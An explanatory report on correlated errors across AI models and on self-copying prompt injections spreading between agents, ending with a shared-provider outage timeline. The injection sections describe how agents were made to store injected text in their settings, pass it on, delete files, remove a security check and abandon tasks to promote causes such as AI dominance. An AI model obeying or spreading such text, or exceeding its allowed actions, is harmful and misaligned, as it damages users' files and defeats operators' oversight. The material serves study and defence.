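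## Experiments on whether models err and act alike

Long before language models existed, engineers asked whether separately built systems fail independently. To make a program more reliable, several people can each write a version from the same specification, and a computer can run all the versions and take the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). It depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

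*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of one program, each by a different programmer. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Some advocates of multiversion programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they set. Multiversion programming is now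 back in use because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. If one model writes all the versions, they could easily be less independent than those written by 27 people.

Toups and Bommasani (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for people whom every available AI system gets wrong. They used records of nine commercial systems, three each for text, images and speech, from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The records cover 1.7 million data points, according to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023). In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than expected. When one system improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another system already got right. The researchers could not tell whether shared data or components were the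 cause, because the companies had not disclosed what they built the systems from.

### Language models answering alone

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 language models. Errors are correlated when different models make mistakes on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's, with 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

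On Helm, when both models in a pair answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Agreement can easily exceed the random rate, however, because a well-written question has at least one tempting wrong answer, which people who knew nothing of each other might also choose.

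One pair of models is harder to explain this way. A model from Google and one from the company Writer both failed about 22 per cent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A firm that used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these shared errors.

The researchers then estimated which features of a pair were associated with shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the increase was 6.6 points for a shared company, 7.6 for a shared base architecture and 5.0 for the same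 difference in accuracy. More accurate models therefore agreed on their errors more often on both leaderboards, but accuracy mattered more than company only on Helm.

Kohli gave nine judges, from seven model families, the simpler task of deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label counted as correct. The effective number of independent judges was only 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed on a label, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

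People also share errors, but less than models do. Kohli estimated that groups of ten human annotators had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the right answer was whatever most annotators chose.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models make similar errors when forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

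The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two models' errors on the same question both include the same outcome. If two people independently guessed random probabilities between 40 and 60 per cent, and half the events happened, their forecasts would be unrelated but their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, because both forecasts would be far too low when an event happened and far too high when it didn't. The human range comes from other research, and the comparison is fair only if those researchers calculated errors in the same way. A better sign of shared bias in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

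### When every model fails

If all the models are wrong on a question, choosing among their answers cannot produce a right one. Chen uses this to limit how accurate any method can be if it returns one model's answer, whether it takes a vote or routes each question to a single model. The best of 67 models solved 83.6 per cent of 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent, so a perfect selector could have solved at most 94.8 per cent.

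Real selectors fell far short of the limit. Chen trained one to choose among 15 models on an easier mix of questions, and it was right 90.6 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for the best single model. When Chen asked a language model to do the routing, it sent every question to the same model. The wording of a question apparently gives little clue to which model will get it right.

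The limit also depends on how the question is asked. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions with four options. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions, so the models had to write their own answers. All the models failed on the same ten questions, or 12.7 per cent, and average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 per cent.

Guessing explains much of the difference. If 52 models each pick one of four options at random, the chance that none is right is about one in three million. Lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test can therefore hide questions that no model can answer. AI agents usually write messages, code or plans instead of choosing from a list, so the higher figure probably better reflects how often they all fail together. With only ten such questions, though, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 6 to 22 per cent. Five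 language models graded the answers, and they may share errors of their own.

Chen counts a joint failure even if the models give different wrong answers. Different wrong answers are less dangerous than the kind of failure Kim and colleagues measured, because an operator who sees the models disagree has a reason to check them.

### Inaccuracy and correlation

Two models can fail together because both are often wrong, or because their mistakes tend to coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these sources for the case where one model checks another and both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p and q of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, then:

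share accepted by both = pq + r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

The term pq is the part due to chance, and the rest is due to correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and r is 0.36. Chance accounts for 4 percentage points and correlation for 5.8, so 9.8 per cent of false claims get past both models. Replacing the checker with an equally accurate one whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent. Replacing it with one that errs half as often, at the original correlation, lowers it to 6.3 per cent.

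The two correlations in this example are averages from a study by Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. The correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. They measured it with probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

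Part of the problem was that two of the families had only one model each, and both were less accurate than average. Without them, the benefit of pairing models from different families was about one percentage point with one type of probe and nothing with the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. A developer choosing a checker would therefore learn far more from testing particular pairs than from knowing who made the models.

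### Faulty questions

The answer keys of these tests contain mistakes, which can make models look more alike than they are, because every model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose the key is faulty on 2 per cent of questions, all models are marked wrong on those, and their errors on the rest are independent. Two models that each get 20 per cent of the rest wrong would have an error correlation of 0.07, while two that each get 1 per cent wrong would have a correlation of 0.66. Faulty keys alone could therefore make more accurate models appear to share more errors.

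Wrong or disputed labels do not seem to explain most of the overlap. Kohli looked separately at 179 items on which at least 80 per cent of the human annotators agreed, so the label was less likely to be in dispute. The effective number rose only from 2.18 to 2.67. Gorbett and colleagues included a dataset of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors. On that dataset, the correlation between models' answers was 0.28, slightly higher than the 0.24 on their noisiest dataset.

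Gorbett and colleagues also found shared errors without using an answer key, by looking for contradictions. A model that accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both statements share an error. On three of the datasets, after adjusting for the models' habit of answering yes, between 8 and 37 per cent of what a typical pair jointly accepted was false. Using contradictions alone, they could show that at least 2 to 11 per cent was false. This is a minimum because the method misses consistent shared errors, such as when both models accept only the false statement.

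These checks show that models do share errors, but they don't establish how much of the increase in shared errors with accuracy is real. Faulty answer keys are more likely to have distorted Kim and colleagues' finding of that increase than their finding that models share errors at all.

### Agents trading in a market

A trading experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on an answer key. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, seven models each decided how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 scenarios, which varied in factors such as the recent price trend and analysts' opinions. The researchers removed the part of each model's decisions that followed from the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remaining parts moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

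Pairs of models with higher average capability had stronger correlations, whether capability was measured by a knowledge test or by people's votes between models. Sharing a provider had no statistically significant effect. Averaging across models could remove at most about half of a single model's variance.

However, the remaining part of a decision is not necessarily a mistake. Two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's opinion will give correlated responses, and capable models may do this more reliably. The sample is also smaller than 21 pairs suggests, because each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data.

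The researchers then simulated markets lasting 100 rounds, in which models from one family traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value as they replaced more of the random traders with models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the least capable of the three models tested, kept the price closest to the true value, with an average error of 1.33 on an asset worth between 90 and 120. The average error was 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, because it placed smaller orders when the price was wrong.

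The results reversed when every agent read the same commentary containing a false claim that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When models did all the trading, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 42 per cent of Sonnet's trades moved the price in the right direction, compared with all of them when the commentary was neutral.

This is better evidence about shared information than about shared models. All the agents in each market came from one model family, so the experiment could not show whether mixing families would have helped. It might not have helped much, since the commentary misled models from both Anthropic and Google. A market of people who read the same commentary would also be a fairer comparison than the random traders, who read nothing and so could not be misled.

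### Agents that need to differ

Acting alike is useful when agents have to settle on one choice, such as a common file format, and harmful when they compete for the same thing. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, distinguished giving the same answer by default from matching deliberately. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. In one version of the task, participants just gave an answer. In a second, they were offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and in a third, for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

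| Partners | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

By default, models matched each other much more often than people did. They matched more when rewarded for matching and less when rewarded for differing, so some of their agreement was deliberate. But when copies of one model were rewarded for differing, they still matched almost seven times as often as people did, and Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 93 per cent of the time.

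Most models reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but two copies often settled on the same obscure answer. They had plenty of other options. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12 per cent of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy lowered the match rate by only about two percentage points.

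This finding is relevant to outages, when thousands of agents may have to choose among several fallback providers. The agents need to spread out, but copies of one model that read the same list may tend to choose the same provider. The experiment did not test this choice, and naming a city is much less constrained than choosing a provider. Developers can also avoid the problem by having ordinary software choose at random.

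### Same company or same model

The studies' findings appear to conflict on whether coming from the same company matters. Kim and colleagues found that it did on both leaderboards, but the trading study found no significant effect. The table adds average error correlations from three other studies.

| Study and test | Same company or family | Different companies or families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
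| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, comparing sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The differences are all small and all point in the same direction. The trading study could easily have missed an effect of this size. It lists two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven can contain only three same-company pairs. Kohli's comparison has only two such pairs, and in each of that study's three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini.

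Using the same model is different from using models from the same company. Chen found that errors in repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies of the same model gave the same default answer 58 per cent of the time, while different models did so 36 per cent of the time.

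*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to the case of two firms building separately on one model. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants wrote their own instructions for OpenAI models and put each test question to a model 50 times. On 28 per cent of the science questions, every participant who tried the question with GPT-4.1 got a confidently wrong result, meaning that at least 80 per cent of their 50 answers agreed and no more than 30 per cent were correct. Writing different instructions did not remove these errors, although on average only two or three participants tried each question, and they may have exchanged code.

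If the furniture retailer and the food wholesaler both build on one model, they should expect many of the same mistakes. Moving one firm to another company's model would probably remove some of the overlap but leave much of it. Moving it to a different model from the same company might reduce the overlap almost as much, although both firms would still depend on that company's servers.

### From tests to deployed agents

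Errors could be more or less alike among deployed agents than among models answering test questions. A deployed agent can look things up, run code and see when an action fails, so it may correct a mistake that the model alone would make. The retailer's and wholesaler's agents each read their own company's records, which should make their errors less alike unless both also rely on the same faulty data feed.

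Developers also give their agents different instructions, but few of these studies tested the effect. Kohli reworded the judges' instructions and found almost no change in their effective number, but gave all nine judges the same new wording. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. Ballestero and colleagues gave models the characteristics of different people, which made copies of one model less alike but did not help different models avoid each other.

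Of these experiments, a hiring simulation comes closest to a real use. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked people at random. But all the firms were filling the same job, so 20 firms with perfect rankings would all have rejected the same 75 per cent of applicants. The simulation therefore measures how much the models agreed, including where they were right.

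A person whom every employer rejects has a stronger complaint if the rejections all result from the same mistake. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the common objections to using a single algorithm for a whole class of decisions fail, and that the others have some force but are not decisive. Bommasani and Bana (2026) describe *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* as the first study to observe real hiring-algorithm decisions across several employers that use the same vendor. The vendor, pymetrics, screens job applicants, so even this evidence concerns a specialised screening tool, not a general-purpose agent.

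Another limitation is that many of the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are much less capable than current ones. If greater capability does make models more alike, today's agents could share more of their errors than these studies found, although they may make fewer errors in total. Shared quiz errors are also weak evidence of whether two models would obey the same injected text, which requires separate experiments.

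### When mixing models reduces error

Mixing models helps a vote when the models are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Chen compared a vote among three different models of similar accuracy with a vote among three answers from the best single model. The mixed group was more accurate in all 60 ways of dividing the data, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

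In a majority vote, two weak models can outvote a strong one. Across all 455 possible groups of three from Chen's 15 models, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. The combined vote of Kohli's nine judges did no better than the best single judge on one dataset and was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on two others. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped. But a developer needs labelled examples to know which model is best, and without them a vote can still be safer than an arbitrary choice.

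The possible gain from using several models is much larger when someone can check the answers. If a program can run a piece of code or reconcile an invoice with an order, only one model has to be right, and the others' mistakes do little more than waste time. With a perfect check, using all 67 models on Chen's mathematics problems would have reduced the error rate to 5.2 per cent, from 16.4 per cent with the best model alone.

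A second model can also help detect errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the two models in a pair disagreed in about 40 per cent of the cases where the more accurate one was wrong. A person who reviewed every disagreement would miss the rest, but would still catch many errors that would go unnoticed with only one model.

Changing the model helped agents that need to make different choices more than it improved accuracy. Pairing different models instead of copies of the same model cut unwanted matches from 27 to 8 per cent. Agents that all rely on one false report need a second source that gets its information elsewhere, rather than a different model.

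## Experiments with prompt injections that copy themselves

A self-copying prompt injection can spread only through agents that meet three conditions. They must read text that outsiders can influence, such as emails, web pages or shared documents. They must also be able to write where other agents read, and they must treat the injected text as an instruction instead of as information. An agent that obeys the text but cannot write where other agents read does not pass it on. The wholesaler's purchasing agent reads suppliers' emails and answers them, so it meets the first two conditions just by doing its job.

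An outbreak grows only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. Researchers call each passage of the injected text from one agent to the next a hop. Text that survives one hop may not survive another, because the agent that receives it may shorten, reword or omit it in what it sends on.

Some worms, like the one Schneier (2026) discusses, use a language model to break into computers through flaws in ordinary software. They differ from self-copying prompt injections because they don't depend on an agent mistaking text for instructions.

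### From Morris II to AgentWorm

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi gave an early demonstration of a prompt injection that copies itself. They called it Morris II, after the worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. According to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, the team came from Cornell Tech, the Technion and Intuit, and tested the worm on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* adds that it stole social security numbers and credit card details in testing, and that the team sent their paper to Google and OpenAI.

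Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that Morris II ran in simplified email assistants and never gained lasting control of an agent, so it stopped spreading once an assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email. They wanted to test software that people use, so they chose OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, and its agents can run commands, edit files and send messages on more than 50 platforms.

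The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated private network, using five models from different developers. A trial counted as a success only if the target agent saved the injected text in its own settings, carried out an unwanted action after a restart and sent the text on to another agent. This happened in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials. Agents that had saved the text never removed it by themselves. In a separate set of 90 trials, the text was always still there after five restarts.

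The text also spread beyond the first agent it infected. Chains of infection, which the researchers stopped at five hops, averaged between 3.0 and 4.8 hops. They were shortest when the agents had to reproduce the text themselves, because the wording grew weaker and vaguer each time.

Zhang and colleagues then projected what would happen among 40,000 agents. In their model, an agent that staff have cleaned can catch the infection again, so an outbreak may settle at a steady level instead of dying out. Suppose staff clean a share c of the infected agents in each cycle of interaction, each infected agent contacts k others per cycle, and a share s of those contacts succeed. Then:

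lasting share infected = 1 − ln[1/(1 − c)] / ln(1 + ks)

The logarithms convert rates per cycle into continuous rates. With five contacts per agent and half of all infected agents cleaned in each cycle, a success rate of 40 per cent gives 1 − ln 2/ln 3, or 37 per cent. A success rate of 84 per cent gives 58 per cent. The table applies the formula to all five models.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Lasting infection, half cleaned each cycle | Lasting infection, 5% cleaned each cycle |
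|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 58% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 56% | 97% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 48% | 96% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 48% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 37% | 95% |

The range of 37 to 58 per cent therefore applies when people are already cleaning a large share of infected agents each cycle. If they clean only one in 20, nearly the whole population stays infected. The population size of 40,000 cancels out, so it doesn't affect these percentages.

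Zhang and colleagues' formula doesn't quite support their conclusion that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. With five contacts per cycle, the infection dies out if staff clean more than 67 per cent of infected agents each cycle in a population running Kimi, or more than 81 per cent in one running Minimax. The projection measures time in cycles rather than hours or days, so it doesn't show whether staff could work that fast.

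The number of contacts matters just as much. The projected outbreak dies out at the average success rate if agents make one contact per cycle and half the infected agents are cleaned. The model also assumes that all agents mix uniformly, but real agents probably deal repeatedly with the same few partners, so an infected agent would soon run out of new ones to infect.

Each curve also assumes that all 40,000 agents run the same model with the program's default settings. Real channels carry a steady flow of other messages, which the test channels lacked, and people may notice a strange request and step in. Zhang and colleagues expect real infections to spread more slowly and to succeed less often per contact. The trials are good evidence that the whole cycle of infection can work on real software, but the projection provides little evidence of how many agents an actual outbreak would reach.

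### Ideas that spread by persuasion

An agent can also pass something on because another agent has persuaded it to. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that spread this way through ordinary messages. The researchers came from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL.

In one set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers gave one agent a cause to promote and allowed it only to send messages. The other five had tasks and could write files and message one another. A language model then read each agent's private notes and counted the agent as infected only if the notes clearly argued for the cause.

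Harmful causes spread less well than mild ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate people spread within teams running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not within teams running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Concern for the welfare of whales or AI systems spread more widely, including among Haiku agents, some of which abandoned their coding tasks to plan software for translating whale calls. Agents that adopted a harmful cause seldom did much about it. Gemini 3 Flash agents sent commands to the surrounding network in only one of 20 trials of the AI-dominance idea, though they altered files to preserve the idea more often.

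Most of this spread came directly from the first agent. When it could reach only one teammate, who then had to convince the rest, few agents became infected. To study spread over more steps, Papadopoulos and colleagues built chains of two-agent meetings. In each meeting, the agents exchanged messages for ten turns each and then forgot the conversation, keeping only what they had written in their files.

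Some ideas lasted for ten hops, but many changed along the way. A message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' hardware and operating system. Agents passed on the altered versions just as readily, so an infection could keep spreading after it had lost its original purpose.

The researchers also tested text that asked for a specific action. The four actions ranged from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files, and all four spread over several hops on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Models again differed widely. Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune, and even the agent that started with the text in its own instructions deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku 4.5, although it had resisted the AI-dominance idea in the team experiments. General ability therefore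 predicted resistance poorly, and a model that rejects one kind of content may still pass on another.

Agents without a task were easier to infect than busy ones, mainly because busy agents got distracted and forgot to pass the text on. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted their partners less and were infected less often.

The experimental conditions favoured spread. Agents in the chains had little else to do, could rewrite their own standing instructions and talked to each partner at length. The researchers developed their prompt injections mainly against Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so a low infection rate in another model may partly reflect less effort to infect it.

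### Warnings and isolation

The two studies differ on how much a written warning helps. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to the agents' instructions, saying that self-spreading ideas exist and that the agents should refuse any request to do something and pass it on. This cut the spread of the action texts to almost nothing. Many warned agents persuaded their infected partners to delete the text. The researchers then tested more than 150 new texts on Haiku agents that had the warning, and none spread past the first hop.

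Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results from warnings that OpenClaw users had written. On the four models they tested, general advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 55 per cent. The strongest warning, which told agents not to change their own settings at the request of outsiders, lowered it to 37 per cent. With those rates, the projected lasting infection falls from about 52 to 34 per cent of agents, assuming five contacts per cycle and half the infected agents cleaned.

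The gap has several possible causes. The short paragraph described the act of spreading, while the OpenClaw warnings dealt with suspicious content and settings. The models were also different. Some of Zhang and colleagues' infections arrived in compromised software add-ons, and half of those still succeeded against the strongest warning. Neither group tested the other's warning, so which difference mattered most is unclear. A sentence or two that protects Haiku may not protect every model.

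Isolation does not depend on the model's judgement. OpenClaw has an option that confines an agent's tools to a sealed temporary environment and discards any changes when the session ends. With this option on, no infection lasted in Zhang and colleagues' trials, whichever model the agent used, because the agent could not save the injected text in its real settings.

A more familiar precaution, limiting the commands an agent may run, blocked every unwanted command but did little to stop the text from spreading. With the limit, 70 per cent of agents still sent the text on, compared with 76 per cent without it. A company that watched only for harmful commands would have found nothing wrong with these agents.

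Papadopoulos and colleagues' results also support blocking changes to an agent's settings. An agent that had saved the text in its standing instructions, which it read at every start, infected its next partner in 55 per cent of attempts. When the agent had saved the text in some other file, the infection rate was 17 per cent, mostly because the agent never brought the subject up.

Few people appear to use the isolation setting. Zhang and colleagues found 50 configuration files on GitHub that came from active installations or users' backups, and none had it switched on, though people who publish their settings may not be typical. Isolation may also prevent an agent from saving useful changes along with an attacker's. It would be less effective against text that an agent copies straight into its next message, because this requires no saved file.

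### Signs of spread in real use

OpenAI found that kind of immediate copying in its own models. Its automated attacker, GPT-Red, searches for prompt injections so that the company can train models to resist them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found self-copying injections on 27 June 2026 and that OpenAI published them on 25 September. Agents copied the injected text into outgoing emails, files and Slack messages. One agent also deleted a folder of reports, and another removed a security check from a program's build instructions.

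All of this happened in simulated tasks, and OpenAI observed no effects outside them. Its published examples show one agent copying the text, not the text spreading from agent to agent, so they are weaker evidence about spread than the two academic studies. The email and file cases involved research versions of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, but the Slack case involved GPT-5.5. OpenAI presented the attack type as new, although Morris II had shown the same basic behaviour more than two years earlier.

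In July 2026, Håkon Måløy disclosed a self-copying prompt injection that affected Copilot for Word, Microsoft's AI assistant for writing documents (Willison, 2026, *AI Worming through Word*). The weakness was in a commercial product, but its discovery is not evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a better place to look for actual spread because tens of thousands of agents were using it at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an archive of 1.4 million posts from up to 18 March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they used keywords and then a language model to find about 2,000 posts that tried to get other agents to pass something on. They then looked for later posts that repeated the same links, phrases or ideas.

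The researchers checked who had written several groups of posts that looked like outbreaks. In nearly all of them, one account or a handful of accounts had written most of the posts, and activity died away soon after those accounts stopped. In the largest group, seven accounts posted at matching intervals. A few other agents followed the request to post, but the researchers saw no sign that those agents infected others. The one partial exception was a group of posts promoting a mock religion for agents. These posts continued for a while after the main account slowed down, but people may have helped to spread the religion.

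The researchers concluded that probably no self-spreading idea had succeeded on Moltbook. They also built a local copy of the network and could not get their texts to spread through its posts alone, which makes the conclusion more believable. However, a keyword search finds open appeals more easily than subtle ones, and the archive contained only public posts, not private messages or company email between agents.

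In one public trial, people sent more than 6,000 emails to an AI assistant trying to extract a secret, and none succeeded. The result is sometimes taken as reassurance about prompt injection in general. It is good evidence that an assistant can withstand a great deal of hostile email, but the trial didn't test spread, because there was only one target and no other agents read what it wrote. The emails also had to make the assistant reveal something it was supposed to protect, while an injection can spread through an agent that merely quotes a message in its reply.

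Papadopoulos and colleagues repeatedly failed to produce a text that would make Haiku agents leak secrets and pass the text on. However, Haiku agents did pass on texts that told them to delete files or run an unknown program, so an agent that resists leaking secrets may still spread other malicious instructions.

### Whether mixing models slows contagion

Text that works on one copy of a model has a fair chance of working on the others, but the experiments don't suggest that either every copy obeys or none does. Even Minimax, the most vulnerable model in the AgentWorm trials, resisted 16 per cent of the time, and Kimi resisted 60 per cent. But an agent that refuses once may comply when it receives the same text again, which is why repeated attempts raised Kimi's infection rate from 22 to 40 per cent.

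Sharing a model also lets its developer protect every copy at once. OpenAI trains GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, rewarding it when an attack works and rewarding the defenders when they resist and finish their task. GPT-Red's training goals now include making injections that copy themselves. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it expects future models to resist such injections better because they will have been trained against them. Customers who use a new model through OpenAI's API would get that protection even if they didn't know about the problem. Firms that stay on an older version would not, and neither would firms running their own copy of an open-weight model until they replaced it.

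Training has not yet removed the weakness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that between 2.9 and 3.8 per cent of injections hidden in emails, web pages, files and similar material still worked in OpenAI's tests of three versions of GPT-5.6. Direct attempts by a user succeeded only about 0.05 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. If a self-copying text worked on 3.8 per cent of contacts, an infected agent would have to reach about 27 others to infect one on average before anyone cleaned it. An agent that handles a company's email could reach that many in a morning.

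An average success rate also does not show how success varies between injections. A rate of 3.8 per cent could mean that every injection works about one time in 26, or that most never work and a few nearly always do. The second case matters most for a shared model, because an attacker who found one of those few injections could use it against every copy. In both cases the developer can train the next version against the attacks it has found, but it has much less time in the second.

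Adding other models would slow an outbreak only if they resisted the same text. The AgentWorm figures show that diversity could even make an outbreak worse. With five contacts per cycle and half the infected agents cleaned, a population running only Kimi settles at 37 per cent infected. If half of those agents switched to Minimax, roughly half the population would stay infected. An outbreak in a population running only Minimax would die out only if more than three-quarters of the agents switched to a fully immune model.

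Switching to another company's model does not guarantee that a prompt injection will stop spreading. The five models in the AgentWorm trials came from five developers, and all of them passed the text on. In the chain experiments, two Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, gave opposite results, so replacing the one that passed the text on with the other would have stopped the spread without changing supplier.

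These comparisons combine results from populations in which every agent used the same model. Neither study reports an experiment on a mixed population, so whether diversity slows contagion in practice remains an open question. Mixing models could help in a way the averages don't capture. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect ideas to change more as they pass through varied agents, and reworded text tends to become less effective. But an attacker might develop a text against several models at once. Some of the texts the researchers developed on Haiku also worked on Gemini 3 Flash.

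Agents that use different models can still share the software around them. All the agents in the main AgentWorm trials ran on OpenClaw, which, whatever the model, let them save an outsider's text in settings they would later obey. Changing the software helped somewhat. In a smaller test with Minimax, an adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, compared with 91 per cent for the similar attack on OpenClaw. Hermes has extra security checks, but it also lets agents save instructions for later. If the retailer and the wholesaler used different models inside the same agent software, isolating both agents' settings would protect them more reliably than changing either model.

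## Outages at shared providers

Agents at unrelated firms can also stop working at the same time without anyone attacking them. On Thursday 3 September 2026, three competing AI services, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, began failing within 80 minutes of one another. Outages are common at each of them, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Any firm that used one of these services as a backup for another was relying on them to fail at different times.

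### The morning of 3 September

The times below are in Pacific Time and come from the three companies' public status pages, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
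| 6:30 | Grok's website, apps and API begin to fail |
| 6:41 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause of Claude's errors |
| 7:43 | A routing error begins to block some users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 8:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 8:25 | Only two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have raised error rates |
| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI closes its incident after a further period of errors |
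| About 10:05 | Grok recovers |

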